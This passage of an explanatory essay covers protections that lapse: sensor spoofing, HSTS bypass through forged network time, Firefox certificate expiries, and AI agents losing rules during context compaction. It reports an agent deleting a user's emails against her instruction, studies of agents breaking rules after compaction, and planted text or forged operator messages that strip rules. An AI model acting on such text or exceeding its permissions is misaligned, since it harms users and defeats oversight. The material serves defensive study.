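Airliners already carry other ways to find their position, including ground-beacon receivers and inertial sensors, which track the aircraft's own movements. But the terrain warning doesn't necessarily use them and may keep relying on GPS. Crew guidance from the 2024 workgroup, published by dlapilota.pl, a Polish site for pilots, warns that deselecting GPS in the flight computer does not protect the terrain warning from false positions.

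### Plausibility checks

An airliner can't move 100 km in a second, and its clock shouldn't jump back a year. The head of the Royal Institute of Navigation recommends better filters for such jumps, among other improvements. These would probably stop many of the false warnings, because military spoofers put little effort into making their signals plausible to an airliner. The filters wouldn't catch a fake position that drifts slowly. If a filter tolerates a discrepancy of 10 m per second, an attacker who shifts the position by 5 m per second can move it 18 km in an hour.

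Comparing the total drift with an independent estimate is a stronger check. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) used false lidar points to shift a robot's estimate of its own position, then detected the attack by comparing that estimate with data from inertial sensors. But inertial errors build up over time, so the check has to tolerate larger differences on a long journey, which lets a patient attacker shift the estimate further without being detected.

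Flooding a lidar with false pulses leaves a random pattern that software should be able to recognise, but the detector also needs a very low rate of false alarms. One check by Cao and colleagues caught every attack in their tests and passed 99.98% of normal data. If each test is one scan and the lidar makes ten scans a second, the remaining 0.02% still means a false alarm about every eight minutes. Their other check, which passed only 82.5% of normal data, would raise nearly two false alarms a second.

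Detecting a jamming attack on a car's LiDAR doesn't recover the objects it hid, such as a pedestrian. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains that the corrupted points are close to random noise, with no structure from which to recover the scene, so its method works from the sensor's raw signal instead. Without such a method, the car can detect the attack but can't reconstruct its surroundings, and the designer has to decide what it does next.

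### Staying on when in doubt

The cautious response to a failed check is to keep the constraint on. A car that detects an attack on its lidar would slow down or stop, even if the road looks empty. Sato and colleagues recommend slowing down as a simple measure, though they call the full response an open problem. Slowing or stopping protects pedestrians but lets an attacker force the car to stop, and an abrupt stop on a fast road is itself dangerous. Slowing gradually while the other sensors keep working is probably the better default.

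The same default works badly for the terrain warning. A system that calls "pull up" whenever it doubts its position would produce more of the false alarms that lead crews to switch it off. A better system would tell the crew that the position is unreliable and call "pull up" only when the evidence supports it. Spider's Web's *Piloci dostaną ostrzeżenie o fałszywym GPS. Europa rozwija kluczowy system* (2026) describes JASPER, a European tool under development that is meant to recognise suspicious satellite signals and alert pilots. Crews would still have to avoid the ground without the forward-looking warning, but they would know they couldn't rely on it. The pilots' federation IFALPA also recommends resetting the systems on the ground after any flight with suspected interference, so that the next crew doesn't start with false data.

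Keeping a constraint on when the signal is uncertain doesn't protect against a convincing fake, because the system detects no uncertainty. For example, a weight on the steering wheel passes any driver-attention check that measures only force on the wheel.

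## What happens when a protection expires by the clock?

A protection on a timer relies on a clock rather than a sensor that an attacker could fool, but most computers set their clocks using messages from the network. Web browsers contain several such protections, and browser engineers have published detailed accounts of how these protections failed.

When a web address begins with "https", the browser encrypts the connection so nobody else on the network can read or alter the page. The site proves its identity with a certificate, a digital document in which an organisation called a certificate authority vouches that an encryption key belongs to the site. Every certificate has an expiry date.

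### A rule with a lifetime in seconds

People often type a web address without the "https", and the browser may then send its first request unencrypted. An attacker on the same wireless network can intercept that request and keep the whole visit unencrypted.

HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS) is the standard remedy. Hodges, Jackson and Barth (2012), in *HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS)*, define a short instruction that a site can send along with its pages:

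Strict-Transport-Security: max-age=7776000

For the next 7,776,000 seconds, or 90 days, the browser must encrypt every connection to that site, even if the user types an unencrypted address. It must also end the connection if anything is wrong with the certificate, without letting the user continue anyway. Each visit restarts the 90 days. After 90 days without a visit, the browser must delete the rule. According to MDN's *Strict-Transport-Security header*, browsers have generally supported the instruction since July 2015.

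The release condition is that the site no longer offers encryption, but the trigger measures only the time since the last visit. Someone who visits a site every 120 days gets no benefit from a 90-day rule, because the protection has always expired by the next visit. A one-year rule would cover every visit after the first.

### Pushing the clock forward

Hodges and colleagues specified the rule's lifetime in seconds rather than as a fixed date, partly so that the site's clock and the user's clock wouldn't have to agree. But the browser still uses the computer's clock to convert the seconds into an expiry date and later to check whether that date has passed. If the clock jumps in between, the rule ends at the wrong time. The standard mentions attacks on network time but leaves them out of scope.

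Selvi, in *Bypassing HTTP Strict Transport Security*, worked out such an attack. He built a tool that answers a computer's requests for the time with a false date, and named it Delorean after the car in the *Back to the Future* films. Virus Bulletin's *Black Hat Europe* (2014) describes his live demonstration that October. None of the operating systems he examined authenticated the time messages by default. With a 90-day rule, the attack could go like this:

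1. On 1 October 2014, a user visits the site at home. The browser sets the rule to expire on 30 December.
2. On Thursday 16 October, the user joins a café's wireless network, which an attacker controls. The rule has 75 days left.
3. The computer requests the time. By default, Delorean looks for a date at least 1,000 days ahead with the same weekday and day of the month, which makes the change harder to notice. The first such date is Thursday 16 November 2017.
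4. By the new date, the rule expired almost three years ago, so the browser deletes it.
5. The user types the site's address. The browser sends an unencrypted request, and the attacker intercepts it.

This is a false release, because the site still offers encryption and only the clock has changed.

How easily an attacker could do this depended on the operating system. Fedora Linux requested the time every minute, and Ubuntu did so whenever the computer joined a network. Windows was much harder to attack because it checked only once a week and ignored corrections of more than 15 hours. As with other plausibility checks, though, an attacker may get past that limit in smaller steps, each under 15 hours. If a user had set Windows to check every 12 hours, the attacker could move the clock to 30 seconds before the next check, wait for it, and repeat. Using up the remaining 75 days would take 150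 jumps, or about 75 minutes.

Browsers also come with a built-in list of sites that require encryption, which protects even the first visit. Selvi reported that these entries could expire too in every browser he tested except Safari. On a mailing list, Langley (2014), an engineer at Google, replied that he believed Chrome would always enforce its built-in entries, whatever the clock showed. Five and a half hours later, Langley wrote that he had found a ten-week limit in the code, which according to the records he had added himself, though he didn't remember doing so. Selvi (2014) conceded that he might have identified the wrong code, but recalled that the protection still worked after the clock jumped forward 900 days and failed at 1,001. The two limits don't match, but a three-year jump exceeds both.

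### What authenticated time changes

A standard way to reject such false dates has existed since 2020. Franke, Sibold and colleagues describe it in *Network Time Security for the Network Time Protocol*. A computer first verifies the time server's identity over an encrypted connection and agrees on keys with it. The computer can then check that each time message came from that server unaltered, answers its own request and is not a replay of an old message. In the café, the computer would reject Delorean's answer, and the rule would last until 30 December.

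The attacker can still block the genuine messages. A computer that then falls back on unauthenticated time is as exposed as before, so it should keep its old time instead. The computer also needs to know the approximate date before it can get the time securely, because it has to check whether the time server's certificate has expired. The standard protects only computers that use it, and *Bypassing HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS)*, a later set of slides on Selvi's attack, still describes the ordinary time protocol as "insecure by default".

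### Pins that ran out in 2016

Authenticated time doesn't help when the date is right but nobody has renewed the protection, as happened with Mozilla's Firefox browser. Firefox downloads add-on updates over an encrypted connection to a Mozilla server. Browsers normally accept a certificate from any recognised authority, so a single careless or hacked authority could let an attacker impersonate that server. Mozilla therefore built in "pins" that restrict which certificates Firefox accepts for particular sites. Once the pins expired, Firefox again accepted a certificate from any recognised authority for those sites.

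Böck (2014), in *attacking hsts through ntp*, had pointed out that a false clock should end such pins too. In 2016 they ended on the correct date:

| Date in 2016 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July | Mozilla generates the pins for version 45.3 of Firefox's extended support release |
| 2 August | Mozilla releases that version, on which Tor Browser is based |
| 3 September | Its pins expire |
| 10 September | The pins in the ordinary Firefox 48 expire |
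| 15 September | The researcher Ryan Duff publishes an analysis, and a Tor Project developer identifies the expiry date as the cause |
| 16 September | The Tor Project releases a repaired browser |
| 20 September | Mozilla releases repaired versions of Firefox |

The check was off for 17 days in the extended release and in Tor Browser, and for 10 days in Firefox 48, or longer for people who updated late. Mozilla (2016) explained that an attacker with a wrongly issued certificate and control of a user's network could have delivered malicious add-on updates. Firefox users without add-ons were safe. Tor Browser, which people use to conceal their identity online, comes with add-ons, so all its users were potentially exposed. Mozilla knew of no such certificate in circulation, and an attacker would have had to hack or compel a certificate authority to get one. Most people were unlikely to be attacked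 this way, but some Tor users are hiding from governments that could compel or hack an authority.

Mozilla's developers discussed the cause under esmedudoit's bug report, *ESR-45/Tor Browser certificate pinning bypass*. The pins should have lasted about 90 days, with an automatic process moving the date forward every week, but the process had broken down. To avoid a lapse, the life of the pins has to satisfy:

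L ≥ W + R + U

Here L is how long the pins last after Mozilla generates them, W is the wait until the release that contains them, R is the time from that release to the next, and U is the time users take to install the next release. For version 45.3, W was 8 days and R was 49 days, so the pins needed to last 57 days plus the users' delay. They lasted 40 days, which explains the 17-day lapse. Pins that lasted 90 days would have left users 33 days to update.

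Repairing the automatic process would not have been enough. The developers noticed that the pins in Firefox 49 would expire on 5 November, three days before the planned release of Firefox 50, and that those in Firefox 50 would expire on 17 December, more than five weeks before the planned release of Firefox 51. The expiry limit was set when releases were always six weeks apart.

Nobody had noticed an earlier lapse either. Duff (2016) reports in *Postmortem of the Firefox (and Tor Browser) Certificate Pinning Vulnerability Rabbit Hole* that the extended release had also run without valid pins from 4 July to 11 August 2015. The 2016 lapse was discovered partly by luck. Someone using the name movrcx happened to test an attack on Tor Browser during the 17 days when it worked, and estimated that attacking Tor users on a large scale would cost about $100,000. According to SecurityWeek, representatives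 of the Tor Project at first mocked the report as not credible. Duff looked into it only because he vaguely remembered that Tor Browser enforced pins more strictly than Firefox, which meant the attack should have failed.

Mozilla gave the new versions later expiry dates and set its update server to send its own pins, which Firefox renews during its daily check for add-on updates. The developers also planned a tool to warn them if any built-in protection would expire before the next release. They planned to verify that a downloaded package belongs to the add-on it replaces, which would make this attack harder even with the pins off.

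### A certificate that ran out in 2019

Since 2015 Firefox has required add-ons to have a digital signature from Mozilla, because malicious ones had been a serious problem. Nearly all of the more than 15,000 add-ons depended on the same Mozilla certificate, which expired just after 1 a.m. UTC on 4 May 2019. Firefox rechecks add-ons about once a day, so they stopped working at different times for different users.

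According to Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage*, the company learned of the problem at about the time the certificate expired, and quickly sent out a change that suppressed the recheck for users whose add-ons still worked. An engineer then had to drive to the secure location that held the equipment for issuing a new certificate. Mozilla began distributing the certificate less than nine hours after the expiry, and it took another 6 to 12 hours to reach most users. Mozilla sent the repair through its fastest channel, a system meant for experiments, so it missed people who had opted out of experiments, as well as everyone using Firefox on Android. They had to wait for a new version of the browser.

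The responsible team had known the expiry date but, according to Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019), thought that Firefox ignored it, partly because engineers had disabled the expiry check for a different type of certificate after an earlier incident. Mozilla's test plan also didn't include running Firefox with a future date. Setting a test computer's clock forward, much as Selvi's attack does, would have revealed the problem in advance.

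The outage was a nuisance for most people, but Tor Browser relies on an add-on called NoScript to block scripts, the programs that web pages run in the browser. *NoScript Temporarily Disabled in Tor Browser* (gk, 2019) announced that the browser's higher security levels no longer worked, so the expiry most affected the users who had chosen the most protection. As a temporary workaround, gk told users who depended on these levels to switch off the signature requirement. This restored NoScript but removed the protection against unsigned add-ons until the user switched the requirement back on.

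Vigier (2019) announced the repair in *Tor Browser 8.0.9 is released* on 7 May, almost three days after the expiry, and reminded users to restore the setting. The update did not restore it automatically, so the bypass stayed in place for anyone who missed the reminder, much as safeguards stayed off permanently on some machines in the German survey.

### Why have an expiry date?

A permanent protection would never lapse by accident, but it could lock people out for good. Duff explains that sites sometimes have to replace their certificates, for example after an attacker steals a key. If an old browser had permanent pins for the previous certificate, it would reject the new one forever. Designers therefore set browsers to stop enforcing expired pins instead of refusing the connection.

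HSTS carries the same risk. A site can cancel its rule by sending a lifetime of zero, but the browser accepts this only over an encrypted connection with no errors, because otherwise an attacker could cancel the rule too. A site that can no longer offer encryption therefore can't cancel its rule. Its users can't click past the error, and they have to wait for the rule to expire unless their browser lets them delete it. If a site mistakenly extends the rule to related addresses that don't support encryption, those addresses become unreachable.

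A longer lifetime protects people who visit rarely, but it also prolongs the lock-out after a mistake, which can last a year under a one-year rule. Hodges and colleagues suggest that server software use a default lifetime of zero, so that nobody starts such a rule by accident.

### Expiring protections and expiring permissions

Both Firefox failures began with an expiry date that nobody had dealt with in time, but the effects were opposite. The pins were a protection, so their expiry removed a check, whereas the signing certificate allowed add-ons to run, so its expiry stopped them.

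| | Expiring protection | Expiring permission |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Firefox's pins | Mozilla's signing certificate |
| If nobody renews it | The dangerous action becomes possible | The permitted action stops |
| How people find out | Often by chance | Something they use stops working |
| Clock error that helps an attacker | Clock set forward | Clock set back |

The same reasoning explains the bottom row. In the café attack, setting the clock to 2017 ends the HSTS rule, but it also makes most certificates look expired, so the user's other encrypted sites start showing errors. Setting the clock back instead makes an expired certificate pass as valid again. In 2019 Mozilla considered doing this deliberately, by changing the date Firefox used to check add-on signatures.

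A sensible design rule is to let permissions expire by the clock, but to end a protection only on evidence that its release condition holds. Approvals for AI agents should also expire by the clock. If a protection must have an expiry date, it should renew automatically, with enough margin for late software releases and users who are slow to update, and someone should get a warning well before the date.

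The rule has exceptions. Some dangers end on a predictable schedule, so a timer is good evidence that they have passed. For example, a lock on a store of short-lived radioactive waste can reasonably open after ten half-lives, when about a thousandth of the original activity remains. Pins are an exception for a different reason, because a permanent lock-out may be worse than a small risk of attack, especially if a second check still protects the updates.

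Letting a permission expire can also be dangerous when a protection depends on it, as NoScript depended on Mozilla's certificate. Tor Browser could have blocked all scripts whenever NoScript was missing. Many websites would have stopped working properly, but users at the higher security levels would probably have preferred that to running every script. Ending a permission suddenly can also be dangerous in itself, so a robotaxi whose permission to drive runs out on a freeway should still be allowed to reach a safe place to stop.

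## How do AI agents lose a rule in the middle of a task?

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that connects a language model to a user's accounts. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting emails anyway. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* recounts that she ordered it to stop in several ways, without effect, then ran to the computer to shut it down. Readers later told her that OpenClaw has a built-in command, the plain message "stop", which her longer messages apparently didn't trigger.

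On his blog, Willison (2026) quotes Yue's explanation that the same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered context compaction, and "during the compaction, it lost my original instruction". The constraint was her instruction to wait, and the release condition was her approval, which she never gave. By her account, the rule disappeared from the text the model was working from, rather than being switched off by a sensor error or an expired timer.

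### How compaction removes a rule

A language model doesn't carry a session in its memory from one step to the next. At each step, the agent's software sends it the text of the session so far, including the user's messages and everything the agent has read. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) defines the context window as the limit on the size of this input. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A long task goes like this:

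1. The user states a task and a rule, which stand near the beginning of the text.
2. The agent reads emails or files, and the software adds their contents to the text.
3. When the text approaches the limit, the software asks a model to summarise the work so far.
4. The software discards the older text and puts the summary in its place.
5. The model continues from the summary. If the summary omits the rule, the model never receives it again.

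If emails average 500 tokens, 200 emails take up 100,000 tokens. A test inbox with a few dozen emails would never reach step 3, so the instruction could work there every time.

A summary has to include which emails remain so that the agent can continue, but it can omit the instruction to wait without stopping the work. Explicitly asking for the rules doesn't reliably preserve them. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. The summarising prompt asked for constraints that should persist, but on average the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a lost rule is rarely recovered.

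In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested what happened to Yue by giving an agent a similar inbox task and the same kind of instruction. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, the user sent only a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had lost the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the other 25 (8%). These results can't establish what happened in Yue's inbox, but they make her explanation credible.

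Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have persisted partly because a summary can also change the task. In one session, the summary changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam.

### Seven models and nine rules

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured the effect across seven models from different developers. Each test session began with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. The agent then did a long series of harmless tasks, and finally the user asked for something the rule forbade. A program checked whether the agent's final action broke the rule, for example by looking for an outside address in the recipient field. The study used nine rules and ran 1,323 sessions, 189 for each of seven set-ups.

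No model broke a rule that was still in the full text. After one compaction, the overall violation rate was 30%, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. When Chen gave the models no rule, they did what the rule would have forbidden in 47% of sessions.

Violations depended mostly on whether the rule survived in the summary. Chen had a separate model check this for five of the seven models, including sessions in which an attacker interfered with the summary. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 sessions where it survived and in 38% of the 315 where it didn't. With only 90 sessions, the true violation rate when the rule survives could still be about 3%. The 38% is not far below the rate with no rule, so an agent that has lost a rule behaves much like one that never had it.

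Across all seven models, agents broke rules less often after compaction than when they were never given the rule. DeepSeek-V4 did the opposite, breaking rules in 16 of 27 sessions (59%) after compaction and 10 of 27 (37%) with no rule. Chen concludes from this that compaction can be worse than never stating the rule, but the difference could easily be chance.

The rise in violations depended heavily on the type of rule:

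| Rule | Type | Rise after compaction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | Company rule | 67 |
| Don't email outside the company | Company rule | 62 |
| Don't send status reports by email | Company rule | 43 |
| Don't spend more than $100 | Company rule | 43 |
| Work only in the approved region | Company rule | 33 |
| Don't delete production data | General safety norm | 14 |
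| Don't read secret keys | General safety norm | 10 |
| Don't disclose a customer's social security number | General safety norm | 0 |
| Don't turn off audit logging | General safety norm | 0 |

The average rise was 50 points for the company rules and 6 for the general norms. Developers train models to refuse to do things like disclose personal data, and that protection remains when the text is gone. A model wouldn't know from its training that this company bans outside email. A safety test that covers only general norms would therefore miss most of the problem.

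Chen deliberately kept the summaries short. In a separate test, the violation rate was 7% with 300-word summaries and 28% with 15-word ones, so the headline figure applies to severe compression. But long sessions also involve severe compression, because the summary doesn't grow with the history. On one data set, the best open-model summariser that Wang and colleagues tested kept about 90% of the rules from 10,000-token histories and 36% from 100,000-token ones.

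### Who writes the summary, and where the rule is stored

The model that summarises the session need not be the one that acts. Chen tried every combination of three models on the five company rules, with 15 sessions each. The violation rates were:

| Summary by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

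GLM looked safe in the main test mostly because of its own summaries. When it worked from a DeepSeek summary, it broke the rules in 53% of sessions. With DeepSeek's summaries, the violation rate still ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model acted, so Chen goes a little too far in concluding that violations depend on the summariser and not the agent. Replacing the summariser may still be the easier fix for a developer, but it can make the agent worse at its job. GPT-5.4's score on reproducing research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43 when Salle and colleagues had a smaller model from another company write its summaries.

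Where the rule is stored matters even more. Most agents have a system message, which holds the operator's standing instructions, and many programs leave it untouched during compaction. Chen found no rise in violations when the rule was in the system message. Violations rose 50 points when the rule was a user's instruction, 45 when it was an entry from the agent's memory, and 33 when it came from a document the agent had opened.

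The result for memory entries seems to contradict the advice Yue received. After the deletions, OpenClaw wrote her rule into a memory file, whose contents effectively survive compaction, according to Tom's Hardware. Both can be right, because a file protects the rule if the software rereads the file after each compaction, but not if the software loads it into the conversation once and then summarises it with everything else.

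Chen also tested frameworks, the ready-made software developers use to build agents. With DeepSeek-V4 and 20 runs each, the violation rate was 65% in LangGraph with a summarising memory, 95% with LangMem's own summariser, and 100% with an AutoGen component that keeps only the most recent messages. GLM, which had no violations after compaction in the main test, reached 70% with LangMem. The exact rates are uncertain with so few runs, but all are far from zero.

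Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, came to a similar conclusion about storage by replaying recorded sessions from AutoGen and from OpenHands, a coding agent, with less and less room for the text. The pressure on the space is:

ρ = D / B

The pressure ρ is D/B, where D is the number of tokens in the ordinary history and B is the number there is room for, so the history no longer fits when ρ exceeds 1. A rule in the protected part of the text survived at every pressure from 0.5 to 3. OpenHands kept a rule in the ordinary history at pressures up to 0.75 but lost it at 1, while one AutoGen component lost it in every case at 0.75.

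Sometimes the rule became weaker instead of disappearing. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of a rule against deleting files unless a particular check succeeds, which a summary might reduce to "cleanup artifacts when appropriate". The agent would still have a rule about deletion, but it would allow almost any deletion.

In the original recordings, the pressure never exceeded 0.113, so none of those sessions would have needed compaction. The danger is mostly in long tasks, such as reading a large inbox.

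### How often it happens in ordinary work

Estimates of how many rules survive summarisation differ widely. Wang and colleagues found that their summarisers kept an average of 17% of the rules they had planted. In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that compaction kept 81% of the users' instructions, or about 75% when a second model judged the same summaries.

The second study is probably the better guide to deployed coding agents, because its sessions and summaries came from real work. Wang and colleagues relied mostly on small or open models. They also built some of their histories by joining more than a hundred separate chats, so a rule from the first chat may have looked irrelevant by the end. But their summarisers also did badly on rules that occurred naturally in programming tasks, keeping at most 28.6% of them.

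The 81% figure doesn't show how much more often compaction lost prohibitions than other instructions. In the real sessions, it lost 36.8% of the instructions about what not to do or touch, but only 6.2% of those about what to build. If the losses were independent, three prohibitions would all survive only about a quarter of the time. An agent can recover what it is building by rereading its files, but a prohibition usually exists only in the conversation. Good progress on the task therefore doesn't show that the agent still has its rules.

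Newer models may write better summaries. In the cheating test, GPT-5.3-Codex lost an average of 2.73 of the three rules per compaction, GPT-5.4 lost 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51. But losing the rules can't have started the cheating there, because the agents that cheated had begun before the first compaction.

A lost rule does harm only if the agent can carry out the forbidden action and has some reason to. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) varied these factors separately in simulated office and computing tasks. When the rule was removed from the summary but the forbidden action was impossible, there were no violations. When the action was possible, the violation rate was 55% without the rule and 9% with it. Time pressure made a much smaller difference.

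In one of the tasks, the agent had to prepare to restore an earlier version of a company's software and wait for approval. Without the approval rule, it went ahead in all 25 runs. Across four such tasks, the agent broke the rules in 87% of runs when the summary omitted them and in none when the summary kept them, so shortening the text did no harm by itself. Ying and colleagues removed the rules deliberately, so the 87% measures how often the agent breaks a rule that is missing, not how often compaction drops one.

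Santos-Grueiro found no such effect on behaviour. In 90 runs with five models, no agent proposed a forbidden action, although the rule was missing or damaged in 20 of them. Zero in 20 is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 14%, still well below the other results. The agents probably avoided forbidden actions because their tool descriptions contained hints about the rule in every run. If so, repeating a rule in the description of the tool it restricts would be an easy second safeguard.

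An attacker can also cause the loss on purpose by planting text in the web pages and documents that the agent and its summariser read. This text can make the summariser omit a rule, even if it contains no request for a forbidden action. A simple version of the attack had an average violation rate of 28%, no higher than ordinary compaction. When Chen searched for the most effective wording against each of three models, the rate rose to between 65% and 100%. A model that resists one attempt may still fail against a more persistent attacker.

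### Putting the rule back

In Chen's remedy, called constraint pinning, the software keeps an exact copy of the rule outside the conversation, inserts it into the text after each compaction, and checks that it is there. This reduced violations to zero in all seven models, both after ordinary compaction and against the simple planted text. The copy took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history.

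Chen found that agents with the pinned rule completed 99% of permitted requests, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the ordinary text. The reminder therefore didn't make agents refuse too much.

Protecting a rule requires identifying it first. Wang and colleagues had a small language model read each user message and copy any rules into a separate list, which the software added to the summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the rules, and agents then chose the permitted option in 93% to 96% of test questions, up from about 54%. Rules missing from the list get no protection, and a rule that a user only implies is especially hard to copy.

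The list also has to be updated when the user's instructions change. If Yue had approved the deletions later, a permanent copy of her instruction to wait would have caused a missed release, because the agent would have kept waiting. If a user withdraws an approval during a task, that change must reach the agent too.

If the rules don't all fit, the software should stop rather than leave some out. In 48 overload tests, Santos-Grueiro found that plain re-insertion ran the model with an incomplete set 25 times. Adding a check before the model ran stopped it in all 25 cases. Stopping is fail-safe for an agent that can wait, though it interrupts the work.

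Pinning still sometimes fails when a forged message withdraws the rule in the name of the operator, the person or company in charge of the agent. When Chen placed such a message in the recent text, agents broke the pinned rule in 17% of 60 runs. Labelling the rule as one that nothing in the conversation could override reduced this to 10%, a difference of only four runs.

Genuine and forged messages reach the model as the same kind of text, so it can't reliably tell them apart. Chen concludes that the operator needs a separate, trusted channel, like the authentication that lets a receiver recognise genuine satellite data. A settings page that only the operator can open would be one such channel. But the model would still read the forged message, so a program outside the model should also check the model's actions against the genuine rules.

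### Prohibitions that fade while still in the text

Re-inserting a rule after compaction helps only if the model follows the rules in its text. In long sessions, a model can stop following a rule even without compaction. In an example from *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), a user told GPT-5.4 never to recommend a product above $50, and eight turns later it recommended headphones for $349.

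*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) compared prohibitions with requirements in 4,416 trials with 12 models. Each agent investigated a fictional computer fault. On its second turn, it read a policy with eight formatting rules, three requiring a phrase and five prohibiting something. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report, and a program checked it against all eight rules. In some trials, Gamage added descriptions of 20 irrelevant tools, about 10,000 tokens in total.

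Mistral Large 3 had the clearest pattern. Without the extra tools, it followed the rules in these shares of trials:

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with an audit tag | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| No headers | 100% | 93% | 87% |
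| No first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| No "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |

The required phrases persisted, but only two of the five prohibitions faded badly. In Qwen 3.5, compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 60% to 10%, while compliance with the other prohibitions stayed at 90% or higher. One required phrase, the audit tag, was also unreliable in Qwen from the start. The results therefore support a narrower claim than the title suggests, namely that prohibitions fade when they go against a strong habit. A long technical report calls for bullet points far more often than for the word "however".

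Extra tool descriptions could reduce an agent's compliance with a rule as much as a long conversation could. At turn 5, they cut Qwen's compliance with the bullet-point rule from 60% to 10%. An operator could cause such a drop just by connecting an agent to more services.

Gamage attributes the fading to attention, because the model gives the policy less weight as other text accumulates. The model may also be imitating its earlier replies, since each one that includes the incident number or breaks the bullet-point rule is an example for the next. Gamage acknowledges that the study's design can't separate the two explanations.

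One control used neutral padding of similar length to test whether the content of the tool descriptions mattered or only their length. In the two models that received it, content accounted for 62% to 100% of the effect. The models with the worst fading did not receive this control, so the cause of their fading is still unknown. Gemma 4 31B largely avoided the problem, breaking a rule in only 2 of 363 trials, but Gamage could not establish why.

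Formatting rules are also a doubtful substitute for safety rules in tests, because a model may treat a ban on revealing passwords as more serious than a ban on bullet points. Gamage expects both bans to fade in the same way but did not test the one on revealing passwords.

### The same effect with safety rules

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on this point in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*. They built 103 scenarios involving email, files, payments and the like, each with a safety rule such as asking before deleting anything. The user gave the rule, talked about harmless matters for 56 to 160 turns, and then returned to the task. These histories were only about 6,000 tokens long and still contained the rule.

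GPT-5.5 completed the task unsafely in 12.4% of runs when the rule appeared only in the long history. The rate was 1.0% both when the user repeated the rule on returning to the task and when the history was short. Four other large models had rates of around 9% or 10%, and a small version of Qwen had 31.1%.

Even modest rates add up over many tasks. If each return to a task carries an independent risk p, the chance of at least one violation in n returns is:

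P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each return has a 12.4% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation in ten returns is 73%, compared with about 10% if each return has a 1% chance. This is only a rough guide because real risks vary from task to task.

These results are harder to reconcile with Chen's, where no model broke a rule that was still in the text. GLM, for example, kept to the rules in a history of 5,900 tokens, almost the same length, so length alone evidently doesn't determine whether a model breaks a rule. Returning to an old task after dozens of turns about other things may make the earlier rule easy to miss. *SEQUOR* (2026) found a steady decline in rule-following over conversations of 50 turns, even when the model had just one rule to follow from the first turn.

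### Checking the action itself

Gamage recommends repeating the prohibitions at regular intervals of at most 7 turns for Qwen and 10 for Mistral. Shen and colleagues' system, STAR-Guard, instead stores each rule with the situations it applies to and adds it to the user's request when a related task comes up. A conventional program then checks every proposed action against the rule before the action takes effect. If the rule requires confirmation before a deletion and there is none, the program blocks the deletion or has the agent ask first.

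With STAR-Guard, GPT-5.5 had no unsafe completions, and the share of tasks it completed safely rose from 76.3% to 94.0%. On the small Qwen model, either measure alone prevented most unsafe completions. Restoring the rule cut them from 31.1% to 4.3%, checking the actions cut them to 2.1%, and doing both cut them to 1.9%. An older Llama model still had 7.2% unsafe completions with both. The checking program can enforce only the rules that a language model has correctly extracted and matched to the task, so a mistake at that stage can disable both measures.

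A robot system can store the information a rule depends on outside the conversation. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes a robot arm that a language model controls over hundreds of steps. By the time the arm nears an obstacle, the instruction to avoid it is tens of thousands of tokens back. Separate tools therefore store the obstacle's position and verify the route before the arm moves. The check then doesn't depend on the length of the session, but the arm could still hit the obstacle if the stored position is wrong.

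## What happens when an approval lapses before the agent acts?

An agent that still has all its rules can break one by relying on an approval that has lapsed. Suppose an agent may not deploy code without permission, and the owner approves one deployment at 10:00. If the owner withdraws the approval at 10:05, or a colleague changes the approved code, the prohibition should apply again. But the agent read the approval at 10:01, and when it deploys at 10:10 it may have no sign that anything has changed.

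The release condition is that the owner approves this exact deployment in its present circumstances, but the trigger is only a record of an earlier decision. That record must still be accurate at commit, when the action takes lasting effect and nobody can withhold it any longer. If the approval was valid at 10:01 but not at commit at 10:10, the deployment is a false release.

### The gap between checking and acting

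An agent that acts on a lapsed approval makes what programmers call a time-of-check to time-of-use error. A program checks a condition, but the condition changes before the program acts on it. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 test tasks for agents in banking, travel, messaging and office work. In 56 of them, an early step read something, such as a calendar, and a later step relied on it staying the same.

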